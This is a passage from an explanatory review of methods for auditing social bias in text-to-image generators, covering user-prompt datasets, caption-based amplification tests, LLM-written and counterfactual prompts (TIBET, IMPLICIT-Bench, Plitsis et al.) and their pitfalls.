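Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, tested *OpenBias* on 17 biases they had planted in image generators, including cowboy hats, blue eyes and Nike T-shirts. They retrained the generators to add an unrelated visual detail when a prompt contained a certain combination of words. For example, a prompt with both "president" and "writing" would produce a bald man in a red tie. The training set for each generator had 400 pictures with the planted detail and 800 ordinary ones, and the captions never mentioned the detail.

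For the detection test, human annotators selected pictures that contained only the planted bias, with 30 pictures per category. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each method had found it. *AutoDebias*, which analyzes the pictures before naming possible biases, averaged 91.6% when given ten pictures at a time. *OpenBias* averaged 31.1%.

These two averages cover different categories. *AutoDebias* has results for all five, while *OpenBias* has them only for general biases such as gender and age (46.6%) and for headwear (15.6%). *AutoDebias* averaged about 97% on those two categories, so the gap is wider when both methods are compared on the same categories. Cai and colleagues say the other results are missing because *OpenBias* was not designed for fine details such as spiky hair. But *OpenBias* did propose hairstyles and glasses when the captions described faces, so different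 captions might have changed the outcome.

The test also favoured *AutoDebias* in other ways. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model than the ones in the published version of *OpenBias*, and the planted details were deliberately arbitrary. A language model given only the prompt "president writing" is unlikely to propose baldness as a bias. The result is good evidence that proposing biases from text alone misses details that the text does not suggest, but it is little help in estimating how often *OpenBias* misses biases that a generator has learned from ordinary training data. A later section describes some that it missed in prompts found by automated search.

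### Does a generator exaggerate its training data?

Captions can also link a generator's output to its training images. Seshadri and colleagues, whose main result is in the first section, compared the two for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They used four templates: "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling" and "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work". They generated 500 pictures per occupation with each template.

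For the training side, they searched the captions for the name of each occupation and took 500 matching images at random. They kept images with a single face and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify gender, discarding any result below 90% confidence. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training images, the amplification for an occupation is

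*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

A positive value means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. The researchers left out occupations whose skew changed direction, then averaged over the rest. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average was 12.57 percentage points.

They suspected that the captions caused much of this. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the templates did. The pattern seen for mechanics also held across occupations, with a correlation of −0.46 between the share of women in the images and the share of captions with a female word.

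For example, women appeared in about 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. A template without a gender word resembles the captions in the second group, and the share of women in the generated images matched that group's share.

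The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with training images whose captions looked more like the templates. In one version, they removed every caption that stated a gender. In another, they used a sentence-similarity model to pick the 500 captions closest to each template. A third version combined both steps. Picking the closest captions also made the meanings more alike. A random caption with the word "president" might refer to the head of a business association, but the generator nearly always drew a national leader, and most of the images with the closest captions also showed one.

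| Training images used for comparison | Average, version 1.4 | Average, version 1.5 | "Face" template, version 1.4 | "Portrait" template, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions without a gender word | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the template | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest captions without a gender word | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

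About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears by the last row. The remainder is statistically significant for the "portrait" and "at work" templates but too small to distinguish from zero for "face" and "smiling".

The final experiment used the original captions as prompts, with ten pictures for each. The average for version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 when counting only captions without a gender word. When a caption stated a gender, the generated picture matched the training image 98% of the time.

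These results are compatible with the template measurements, since a user who types "a photo of the face of an engineer" still gets about 10% women. But the study undermines one explanation for that figure, that the generator learned a 25% share and then made it more extreme. The generator seems mostly to have reproduced the skew among captions of the same kind as the prompt.

Users still see amplification, because the training images contained more female engineers than the plain prompt produces. The generator had learned to show many of them only when the prompt said "female". Whether this counts as amplification depends on whether one is asking how the model learned or what it shows. Seshadri and colleagues study how the model learned, and they suggest that developers could rewrite training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

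The study also covers only binary gender, occupations and two closely related generators from 2022. Its templates gave conflicting results, with "attorney" producing mostly men in one and mostly women in another. A later section discusses this problem.

Nobody seems to have repeated the caption-matching test on a newer generator. Girrbach and colleagues' LAION-400M study also used early Stable Diffusion models and did not match the captions to the templates. Their larger audit of five generators and Gupta and Brown's audit cover later models, but both compare the output with the US workforce. A generator can exaggerate the workforce's skew just because its training data does, so those results cannot show whether Seshadri and colleagues' finding holds for newer generators.

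### What people ask for

The standard public source of user prompts is DiffusionDB. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected it from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat platform, where users typed prompts to a bot and received pictures in a shared channel. It holds 14 million images and 1.8 million distinct prompts, 98.3% of them in English.

These prompts often contain style terms such as "highly detailed" and "intricate", as well as the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Xie and colleagues examined DiffusionDB and two other collections from the same period and sorted the 50 most frequent terms by what they described. Twenty-five, such as "cinematic" and "oil", described form, while nine described the subject and three the intended effect.

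Style terms make it harder to trace a skew to its cause. If a generator shows mostly women for a prompt that contains a job title, an artist's name and "beautiful", any of the three may be responsible. An auditor can cut everything after the first comma, but this leaves something close to a template and loses much of the realism that was the reason for using a real prompt.

Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, studied how DiffusionDB prompts describe people. They searched for words such as "woman", "girl", "man" and "guy" and dropped prompts that mentioned both genders. Of the remaining prompts, 67.8% were about women and 32.2% about men. The typical prompt about a woman was also longer.

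The vocabulary also differed. Words such as "beautiful", "sexy" and "bikini" were linked with women, while "masculine", "bearded", "handsome" and "old" were linked with men. A simple classifier correctly identified a prompt's group from its words about 78% of the time. "Engineer" was among the words linked with women, contrary to the usual stereotype.

The keyword search was crude. The painter Guy Denning was strongly associated with men, possibly because "guy" was one of the keywords. The search also missed the many prompts that named a person without using a keyword. Over 65,000 images, for example, had "Donald Trump" in the prompt. The data do not include the users' own gender, so the study cannot show whether men and women write different prompts.

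Even so, the results matter for bias audits that use DiffusionDB. If an auditor runs the prompts unchanged and counts the women in the images, the total mixes what users requested with the generator's defaults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the prompts about people state a gender, that 68% of these ask for a woman, and that the generator always follows the prompt. If it shows women for 25% of the remaining prompts, the overall share is 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 25%, or about 42%. This looks fairly balanced, although the generator heavily favours men when the prompt doesn't state a gender.

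The auditor therefore has to select neutral prompts first. Deleting the word "woman" is not enough, because "beautiful" or a celebrity's name can also indicate gender. Strict filtering removes these prompts, but the remaining ones no longer fairly represent what users ask for. It may be better to report the two groups separately, using neutral prompts to measure the generator's defaults and the rest to measure whether and how it follows requests.

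### A prompt collection as a distribution

Abdel Magid and colleagues treat a set of prompts as a probability distribution. Auditors can design the distribution, for example with equal numbers of prompts about young and old people, or use an empirical one by sampling real prompts. Their method, Concept2Concept, draws *N* prompts from the distribution and generates *K* pictures for each. An object detector then lists the things, or "concepts", in each picture. A concept's frequency is the share of all *N* × *K* pictures that contain it.

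This is the weighted average from the first section, except that *b(p)* is now the share of pictures that contain a given concept, such as a wheelchair. The weights come from the sampling, so frequently requested subjects count for more. The method also measures how much a concept's frequency varies between prompts, which separates concepts that appear regardless of the prompt from those that only certain prompts trigger. It also counts which concepts appear together, so auditors do not need to write a question in advance, although they are still limited to what the detector can recognise.

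The researchers applied this to Pick-a-Pic, a collection of user prompts in which people had chosen the better of two generated pictures. Developers use the collection to train a model that scores image quality. The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 prompts and examined the existing pictures that users had preferred. "Girl" and "woman" often appeared together with "naked", "underwear" or "lingerie". Some of the prompts behind these pictures had asked for nothing sexual, such as "Japanese redhead woman", which had produced a naked person. The pictures also included child sexual abuse material. The collection's makers took it offline after hearing of the findings.

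The prompts had already been filtered by keyword, but this could not catch harmful pictures from harmless prompts. Templates about jobs would probably have missed the problem too. But the pictures came from several models, and users had picked the ones they preferred, so the associations reflect the users' preferences as well as the models' defaults and can't be attributed to any one generator. To separate the two influences, an auditor would have to run the neutral prompts again on a single generator and keep every picture.

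### Whose prompts, and from when?

DiffusionDB contains prompts from people who had access to Stable Diffusion before its public release in August 2022. Wang and colleagues expected these users to be AI art enthusiasts who had used other generators, and warned that their prompts might not represent those of beginners. They also noted that comma-separated keywords were less common in prompts for DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, so this style may not carry over to other generators from the same year.

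A few users supplied a large part of DiffusionDB. Xie and colleagues counted 10,380 users, with a median of 62 prompts each. One user had submitted 19,556, or nearly 1% of the total. An audit that samples prompts at random gives that person more than 300 times the weight of a typical user.

Despite its age, the collection is still used. *Fleet* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated images, takes 5,000 prompts from it as its "authentic user input". *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a benchmark for image generators, used GPT-4 to sort 100,000 of the prompts by subject and style, then sampled them to balance the categories. This improves coverage of rare subjects, but the sample no longer reflects how often users asked for each one.

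Newer collections include Civiverse, which contains over six million prompts from 52,905 contributors to CivitAI, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. It covers October 2023 to April 2024, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) analysed it in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*. *ImageGem* (2025) also draws on CivitAI and adds users' reactions to the pictures. For Midjourney, *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) lists a public set from June and July 2022 and describes collecting a larger, more recent one. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses messages from Midjourney's Discord server that include the date, the model version and the language.

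Newer prompt datasets can still be repetitive. In Civiverse, between 40% and 50% of each month's prompts were repeats, and the wording became more uniform over the seven months covered. One common pattern begins with "1 girl" and continues with an age, a pose and details such as "glossy lips". Because these prompts specify gender, an auditor can't use them to test which gender a model generates by default, but could still use them to study race or body type.

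The choice of weights also makes a large difference in Civiverse. Users who never repeated a prompt made up 39% of the contributors but wrote only 3% of the distinct prompts, so their weight would depend on whether an audit sampled users equally or sampled distinct prompts. Counting repeats would lower their share even further. None of these choices is correct in general. Counting repeats describes the pictures that the site produces, while weighting by user describes what its members experience.

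All these collections come from Discord servers or CivitAI, where people share pictures and copy each other's methods. None of them includes prompts typed into general chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini, where a request can be an ordinary sentence in the middle of a conversation. Plain captions may resemble those requests more closely than DiffusionDB's prompts do, but nobody outside the companies can check this without logs.

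Privacy is one reason such logs are scarce. Prompts can contain names and other personal details, and the people who typed them seldom expected researchers to read them. Wang and colleagues replaced usernames with codes and offered a form for removing prompts, but the codes still link each person's prompts to one another. The Midjourney data in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* have a column for usernames.

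Unsafe content is another problem with prompts from real users. *PromptMap* (2025), a paper on a tool for browsing example images, reports 4,357 detections of sexual or otherwise unsafe content per 10,000 prompts in DiffusionDB, against 538 in a set written by a language model. Filters can remove such prompts, but they make many mistakes. When Wang and colleagues checked their own detector by hand, only 36% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. If a filter reacts to words that users often apply to women, it will also change how many women appear in the collection. Auditors should therefore compare the subjects and gender words before and after filtering.

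## Prompts written by language models

Auditors without access to real users' requests can have a large language model write prompts instead. It can produce sentences about almost any subject in seconds, and auditors can tell it what to leave out. But the model has biases of its own, and its output partly determines which prompts the audit uses and therefore how much each kind of prompt counts in the final average. The extent of this influence depends on the task auditors give the model.

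### From filling a slot to writing the whole prompt

The narrowest use of a language model is to fill slots in a template, as in the audit by Girrbach and colleagues. This makes thousands of untidy phrases usable, and the auditor gives up almost no control, but the prompts still cover only what is on the auditor's lists.

A model can also propose contexts, such as places where a nurse might be, which yields combinations that few auditors would think to write. But it will probably suggest typical places, such as a ward for a nurse and a garage for a mechanic, so the setting changes along with the job. Auditors can prevent this by pairing every job with every setting. Kolli and colleagues combined occupations with activities and places, and a later section covers their findings.

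A third use of language models is to expand short prompts, as GPT-4o did for *BIGbench*. Expansion adds details that word lists don't include, such as clothing and lighting, but it reduces control over the prompts because these details differ between occupations.

When a language model writes counterfactual prompts, it must keep the scene and change one attribute. Auditors can then test attributes and scenes that don't fit a template, and the comparison stays controlled as long as the model changes nothing else. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts written this way. The sets are based on stereotypes that people wrote for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of language models. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each stereotype to a subject and two opposing attributes, then wrote a neutral prompt and two counterfactuals. In one set, the neutral prompt is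 "A mover helping with relocation", and the counterfactuals replace "a mover" with "a man mover" and "a woman mover".

With the intermediate step, two other language models judged the scenes for 300 stereotypes slightly more consistent than when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts directly from the original sentences. The requested contrast appeared in about 20% of cases either way.

The language model has the most freedom when it writes whole prompts under an instruction to stay neutral. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used software from Aymara, Contreras's own company, to write 75 prompts about people at work. The instructions banned words that state or imply gender and asked for a mix of junior and senior jobs. Three versions of the instructions each requested 25 professions: stereotypically male, stereotypically female, and those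 with no strong gender association.

Contreras ran the prompts on 13 commercial generators in the summer of 2025, with one picture per prompt. Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for the male professions, 22.5% for the female ones and 68.3% for the rest. The overall share was 61.0%, but this figure depends on the request for equal numbers of male, female and other professions. With one open-ended instruction, the mix would have depended on the language model.

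The professions that the model treated as having no strong gender association were also not all balanced in practice. In US labour statistics, which Contreras collected with the help of four language models, men made up 49.8% of workers in these professions on average, but the share ranged from 27.5% to 84.0% across individual professions.

### How TIBET tests a single prompt

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) uses a language model to choose both the biases to look for and the prompts that test for them. It examines one prompt at a time because an average over many prompts can hide a bias that only some of them trigger. *OpenBias* also uses a language model to propose biases, but takes its prompts from captions.

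First, GPT-3.5 Turbo lists the "axes" along which a prompt might lead to bias. For "a computer programmer", it proposed gender, ethnicity, age, clothing, ability and workspace. It then writes counterfactuals for each axis, with instructions to change only one concept at a time. The image generator makes 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual. Six axes with four counterfactuals each would take 1,200 pictures.

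A VQA model, MiniGPT-v2, then writes a caption for each picture and answers a question about each axis. The program counts the words in these texts, merges synonyms and divides by the number of pictures. Let *u(i)* be the resulting frequency of word *i* for the original prompt and *v(i)* its frequency for one counterfactual. The Concept Association Score (CAS) measures how much the two sets overlap:

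CAS = Σ min(*u(i)*, *v(i)*) / Σ max(*u(i)*, *v(i)*)

It is 1 if the frequencies are identical and 0 if the two sets share no words. A generator without a bias on some axis should produce pictures about equally similar to all the counterfactuals on that axis. The tool therefore measures how unequal the scores are, using their mean absolute deviation (MAD). For *K* counterfactuals with scores *c(k)* and mean *c̄*,

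MAD = (1/*K*) Σ |*c(k)* − *c̄*|

The final bias score is the square root of this value divided by its maximum, which is 2(*K* − 1)/*K*². It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original prompt is "a nurse" and that only three words appear in the answers:

| Word | "a nurse" | "a female nurse" | "a male nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| man | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
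| hospital | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the female counterfactual, the smaller values in each row add up to 1.7 and the larger ones to 1.9, so the CAS is 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.89. For the male one it is 0.9 / 2.7, or 0.33. The mean is 0.61, and each score is 0.28 from it. With two counterfactuals the maximum deviation is 0.5, so the bias score is √(0.28 / 0.5), or about 0.75. If half of the "nurse" pictures showed women and half men, both counterfactuals would have a CAS of 0.57 and the bias score would be zero.

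The word "hospital" has nothing to do with gender, but without it the bias score would be 0.87. The score therefore depends on how much unrelated content the VQA model's answers contain, and it can't be read as a share of pictures. It is better suited to ranking the axes of one prompt. Chinchure and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate the bias in samples of ten pictures. The tool's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.51, and its top-ranked axis matched people's choice for 75% of the prompts with at least three social biases.

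The team also applied the CAS to 11 occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.56 for the male counterfactuals and 0.44 for the female ones. Version 2.1 averaged 0.52 and 0.48, which the team interprets as lower gender bias. But elementary school teachers and librarians leaned female while chefs and most others leaned male, so some of the skews cancel in these averages. Testing prompts one at a time was meant to avoid this problem.

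### Axes that the model does not propose

If GPT-3.5 does not propose an axis, the tool writes no counterfactuals for it, asks no questions about it and gives it no score. A reader could easily mistake the missing score for an absence of bias.

Chinchure and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 prompts, each with ten possible axes, and asked which axes might lead to bias. GPT-3.5 had proposed 54% of the axes that the workers selected, or 87% counting only common social biases such as gender. The workers agreed with 90% of GPT-3.5's proposals.

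The true share of missed axes could be higher, because workers could only choose from ten options and couldn't add their own. The options were GPT-3.5's proposals and a random selection of others. Workers also saw no pictures, which might have suggested more axes.

The published proposals are also inconsistent. "A designer working on a new car" has an axis for race but "A designer working on a cute hat" does not, so an auditor could not compare the two designers on race. "Camel wearing boots in the desert" appears twice in the list with five axes each time, but the two sets share only "cultural" and "environmental".

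The captions offer some protection, because the tool also lists their most frequent words for each prompt. An auditor might notice from this list that most of the generated programmers wear glasses, even if nobody had proposed glasses as an axis. For social biases, a simpler remedy is to test a fixed set of axes for every prompt and treat the model's proposals as additions.

### Counterfactuals that change too much or too little

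A language model may not follow the instruction to change one concept at a time. One test prompt for *TIBET* was "Two Indian Astronauts having Indian Buffet on Mars". ChatGPT's counterfactuals for gender included "Two Female Astronauts having Indian Buffet on Mars", which also removes the astronauts' nationality. Another, about an astronaut and a cosmonaut, does not mention gender. For the concept of space exploration, ChatGPT wrote "Two Engineers having Italian Pasta on Mars", which changes the job and the food.

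Google's Bard wrongly labeled the prompt as specifying male astronauts, then generated counterfactuals that added women but none with only men. This built the assumption that astronauts are male into the test. Chinchure and colleagues chose ChatGPT over Bard and Llama 2 because its suggestions were more varied and consistent.

Even a correct counterfactual prompt is useful only if the image generator follows it. Chinchure and colleagues regarded failures as rare and saw no problem with the two Stable Diffusion versions they used. Dai and colleagues found many failures on newer generators, especially where the default was strongest. When all three of Qwen-Image's pictures for a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite, and it drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures for the opposite. In the same situation,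 Stable Diffusion 3 followed 38% of requests for the opposite and drew the stereotype in 48% of those pictures.

Those rates are not typical of all prompts, because the team started with 4,705 candidate stereotypes and kept only those for which Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype. Still, such failures would make a method like *TIBET* understate bias. Suppose that 60% of the pictures for "a male nurse" in the example above still showed women. Those pictures would then resemble the ordinary "nurse" pictures more closely, and the bias score would fall from 0.75 to 0.42. Auditors should therefore check that the counterfactual pictures show what the prompt requested before comparing them with others.

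### Templates against LLM-written prompts

In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) compared templates with prompts written by a language model. They focused on a guided search, covered in the next section, but also tested the language model without guidance.

The templates had the form "A photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". For the other set, Mistral 7B continued the phrase "A photo of a person working as a", with instructions not to mention gender or use gendered pronouns. The researchers planned 100 prompts per method, removed any that revealed the attribute, and generated ten images from each remaining prompt. A classifier then labelled the faces.

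They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, and two debiased versions of it. One had a text encoder that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce demographic bias. The other used DiffLens, which adjusts the generator's internal activations while it makes a picture. For race, the classifier had four categories, so equal shares would be 25% each.

| Share of pictures | Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
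|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Templates | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Men | Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| White | Templates | 77% | 28% | 46% |
| White | Language model | 76% | 48% | 59% |
| Black | Templates | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| Black | Language model | 6% | 13% | 24% |

The margins of error for the shares of men were about 1 to 2 percentage points for the templates and 5 to 6 for the LLM-written prompts, so the gender gaps are probably not due to chance. An auditor using only the templates would have found the first two generators nearly balanced by gender, although both clearly favoured men when given the LLM-written prompts.

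LLM-written prompts raised the share of men on all three generators, by 16, 10 and 13 points. The DiffLens version had shown too few men with the templates, so the increase moved its result closer to half. LLM-written prompts are therefore not always better than templates at exposing bias.

The gap also varied on other generators. It was 12 points on Stable Diffusion XL (73% men against 61%) but 2 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (68% against 66%), well within the margin of error. On two generators from 2024, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the LLM-written prompts gave 55% and 51% men. Plitsis and colleagues report no template results for those two, and an average near 50% could again result from opposite skews cancelling out.

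### Did the jobs or the wording make the difference?

The two sets of prompts differ in both wording and occupations. Plitsis and colleagues think the occupations explain much of the result on the original generator. According to them, the templates included some jobs associated with men and others with women, so the skews cancelled out. The language model probably chose more jobs associated with white men.

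A modest change in the mix of jobs would be enough to reproduce the whole gap, without any effect of wording. The invented generator from the first section shows men in 5% of its images of nurses and 95% of its images of mechanics. A set of 47 nurse prompts and 53 mechanic prompts would therefore give about 53% men. Changing 18 of the nurse prompts to mechanic prompts would raise that to about 69%.

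The instructions given to the language model can also shift the gender mix. In another test, the researchers told Mistral to bias the pictures subtly towards one gender while appearing neutral. On the original generator, prompts meant to favour men produced 85% men, and those meant to favour women produced 46% women, up from 27% with the ordinary instructions. The job categories in Contreras's audit had an even larger effect.

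The results on the fine-tuned generator are harder to interpret. Plitsis and colleagues argue that its 49% men on the templates reflects real debiasing, not opposite skews cancelling out across prompts. The average is consistent with both explanations, but publishing each prompt's distance from 50% would distinguish them. The templates were also an easy test for this generator because they came from the same research as the fine-tuning. The 59% men on other prompts could mean that the debiasing carries over poorly to new wording or to new jobs, or that some skew remains on every job and the language model chose more of the jobs that skew male.

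The race results are better evidence of a failure to generalise. On the original generator, both prompt sets gave almost the same share of white people, 77% and 76%. After fine-tuning, the share fell to 28% with the templates but only to 48% with the LLM-written prompts. If this gap arose only because the LLM-written prompts named jobs that the generator associates with white people, it should have appeared before fine-tuning too, unless the share was already too high to leave much room for a gap.

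Plitsis and colleagues report how predictable the text of each prompt set is, a value that depends only on the prompts. In the results for white people, the value for the LLM-written set is 79 on the original generator and 50 on the fine-tuned one. The two generators therefore seem to have received different batches of prompts, which weakens the comparison. In the results for gender, the value is the same for both generators, so they probably received the same batch.

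A fair test would use the same occupations in both forms. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test on a wider range of subjects. For 300 of their candidate stereotypes, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a plain template ("a photo of" plus the subject) and a second scene to add to the original. Stable Diffusion 3 made the pictures, and a model judged which of the two opposing attributes each picture showed, if either. The analysis covered the 246 subjects that can appear alone in a picture.

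Wording affected the results. The average squared difference between a subject's lean in the original scene and its lean in the template was 0.198, about twice the 0.095 found after randomly shuffling the labels. But LLM-written scenes did not consistently make the attributes more visible. The judge identified an attribute in 33% of pictures for the original scenes, 25% for the templates and 20% for the second scenes. Wording can therefore greatly change the result for a single subject without shifting a whole prompt set in one direction. This makes the choice of jobs a more plausible explanation for the consistent shift towards men in the Mistral prompts, though only an experiment with matched occupations could settle it.

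### Prompts that give the attribute away

Telling a language model to keep its prompts neutral reduces attribute leakage but does not prevent it. Plitsis and colleagues therefore used a language model to filter out prompts that mentioned the attribute directly or revealed it through a pronoun or a name. This filter removed at most 1% of the ordinary LLM-written prompts about gender.

At least one obvious case remained among the paper's published examples, a prompt for a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being". The paper presents it as an example of a subtle contextual cue, but the word "her" specifies a woman. Either the filter missed it, or the researchers did not apply the filter to their examples. The prompt comes from the guided search, not the unguided set, so it does not affect the 69% figure.

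Even a few prompts that leak a person's gender can change an average. If 10 of 100 prompts reveal that the person is a woman, and the generator follows them, its share of women would rise from 30% to 37%.

Gendered descriptions are harder to find than pronouns and names, because every detail in a prompt could have some association with gender. Another of the published examples describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl. No word states the gender, but a man in this picture would surprise most people. A doctor with "compassionate eyes" is different, because the phrase doesn't exclude a man. Auditors can ask whether a picture of the other gender would contradict the prompt. If it would, the prompt tests whether the generator follows instructions. If it would only be less expected, a skew in the pictures is the kind of association that a bias audit should find. The red dress falls between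 these cases, and auditors need to decide how to classify such prompts before they see the pictures.

A filter's result depends on how strict its question is. Dai and colleagues asked four language models to classify each final prompt as neutral, stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. The four models classified between 74% and 89% of the neutral prompts as neutral. In the separate test with 300 candidates, GPT-5.6 checked for any cue that pointed to one side. It found none in 98% of the templates and 75% of the second scenes, but only 37% of the original scenes. The model had written the original scenes from sentences that contained the stereotype, which probably explains why so many retained a hint of it.

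Pictures from scenes with a cue for the stereotype leaned further towards it than those from the templates, and pictures from scenes with a cue for the opposite leaned the other way. But even scenes without a cue gave results that differed from the templates' by more than chance would explain, so removing cues does not make a detailed scene equivalent to a bare template.

Models that check for leaks may also miss some of them. One neutral prompt describes a person driving a golf cart to help someone at a resort. Human raters gave the resulting picture 4.25 on a 0-to-5 scale of racial stereotyping, while one of the two models used as judges gave it 0. A language model that misses the racial associations of a scene like this would be poor at filtering them out.

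Deleting leaky prompts can also change the mix of jobs, for instance if the language model uses "her" mostly for nurses. Rewriting those prompts without the pronoun preserves the mix.

### Why a fluent prompt may not be realistic

Plitsis and colleagues measure how natural their prompts are by perplexity. For a prompt with *N* tokens (words or parts of words) *s*₁ to *s*<sub>N</sub>, the formula is

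PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*s*<sub>i</sub> | *s*₁ … *s*<sub>i−1</sub>) )

where *p* is the probability that a language model, here GPT-2, assigned to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 71 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 71 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

In the gender comparison on the original generator, perplexity and GPT-5's ratings disagreed on which set of prompts read better. The LLM-written prompts had a lower perplexity than the templates (71 against 96), as expected, since text from one language model is predictable to another. The templates also end in the odd phrase ", a person", which probably raises their perplexity. GPT-5 rated the templates higher on fluency (4.24 against 3.69) and coherence (4.62 against 3.88), and rated the two sets almost equally on plausibility (3.80 and 3.76).

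Neither compares the prompts with what people type. Many prompts in DiffusionDB are strings of style terms and artists' names, which GPT-2 would probably predict poorly. A real request could therefore have a higher perplexity than an invented sentence that nobody would send. Perplexity can help catch the gibberish that some automated searches produce, but a low value doesn't show that a prompt is realistic.

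Plitsis and colleagues describe their LLM-written prompts as ones that typical users could plausibly enter, but the instructions in their appendix do not ask for realism. They ask only for a single sentence that produces a photo of a person and follows the rules on neutrality. Including examples of real requests in the instructions might make the prompts more realistic. To test this, an auditor could compare the length, vocabulary and subjects of the generated prompts with those in a log from the product under audit, or check whether a classifier can distinguish the two.

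### Repetition and the choice of model

A language model can write 1,000 prompts as easily as 100, but the additional prompts may add little variety. In Mistral's unguided set, 38% of the words and 79% of the three-word sequences were distinct. These ratios usually fall as a set grows, so they are not comparable between sets of different sizes.

Repeated subjects matter more than repeated words. Plitsis and colleagues list 23 generated prompts that gave balanced results, and four of these prompts describe a scientist or engineer with a test tube. Averaging over such a list unintentionally gives laboratory work a large weight. Similar prompts are also not fully independent, so a margin of error that treats each one as a separate test will be too small. Contreras instructed the model not to repeat professions, which prevents the most obvious duplicates. Auditors can also group similar prompts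 and give each group the same weight.

The choice of language model matters more when the model has more freedom. Girrbach and colleagues compared four models on filling slots and got nearly identical results. But ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Bard gave clearly different answers on the open-ended task of proposing biases and counterfactuals. Chinchure and colleagues used the version of GPT-3.5 available in October and November 2023, and a newer model would probably propose different axes for the same prompts. An auditor who repeats such an audit a few years later with a new language model and a new image generator cannot tell which of the two caused a change in the results.

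Dai and colleagues used settings that make GPT-5.4-mini choose the most likely wording each time. This makes the prompts easier to reproduce while that version remains available, but saving them is more reliable.

### Keeping generated prompts under control

Fixing the subjects in advance solves several of these problems. If the occupations come from an official list, the language model can't skew the results by choosing more engineers than nurses, and auditors can compare the results with labour statistics. The model can still vary the scene. Auditors can also include a plain template for each subject, as Dai and colleagues did in their test, to see how much the added text changes the results.

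To test how much a result depends on the language model that wrote the prompts, an auditor can have models from different companies write prompts for the same subjects under the same instructions. The auditor can then report the share of women in the generated images separately for each model. If the shares differ by more than sampling error, the result partly reflects which model wrote the prompts. Pooling the prompts without reporting separate results would hide this. Similar shares would not rule out such an effect, because models trained on similar text may write prompts with the same biases.

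People should also read the prompts. Dai and colleagues had twelve volunteers review 100 of their prompt sets, and in 76% of the judgements the volunteers recognised the association as a real stereotype. But the researchers relied on language models, not the volunteers, to check whether the neutral prompts were neutral. A person could check 100 short sentences in about an hour and would be unlikely to miss a gendered word such as "her".

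Publishing the prompts lets others look for such mistakes. Dai and colleagues have released theirs, with the pictures and scores. Contreras published the instructions and some examples but withheld the full set so that developers could not tune their generators to it. As a result, outsiders can't check the company's prompts for leakage or see which jobs its software selected. As with template fillers, auditors could instead publish one set and keep a matched set private. If a later generator did much better on the public set than the private one, its developer might have trained on the published prompts.

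## Searching for prompts that reveal bias

The prompts covered so far measure how skewed a generator is on a set that somebody wrote or collected. Automated search tests how skewed the generator can become on a prompt that still looks neutral. A program tries many prompts, measures or predicts the skew in the pictures, and uses the results to choose which prompts to try next.

The two questions need different statistics. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines both for language models, and the definitions also apply to image generators. The worst-query risk is the highest probability of some behaviour among a set of prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts, drawn as users would send them, for which that probability exceeds a threshold. In a bias audit, the worst-query risk is the largest *b(p)* among the prompts tested, and the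 behaviour frequency might be the share of users' prompts that give more than 90% men.

Searching for the most biased prompt doesn't measure how often users encounter that bias. If a program finds a prompt that produces 95% men, users may send similar prompts every day or never. A longer search might also find a more extreme prompt, so 95% is only a lower bound on the worst case, and only if new images from the same prompt confirm it.

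*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) takes the opposite approach, running four plain prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. This measures the models' defaults for those four prompts precisely, but it could not detect a skew that appears only when a prompt mentions a laboratory or a serious expression.

### How Bias-Guided Prompt Search works

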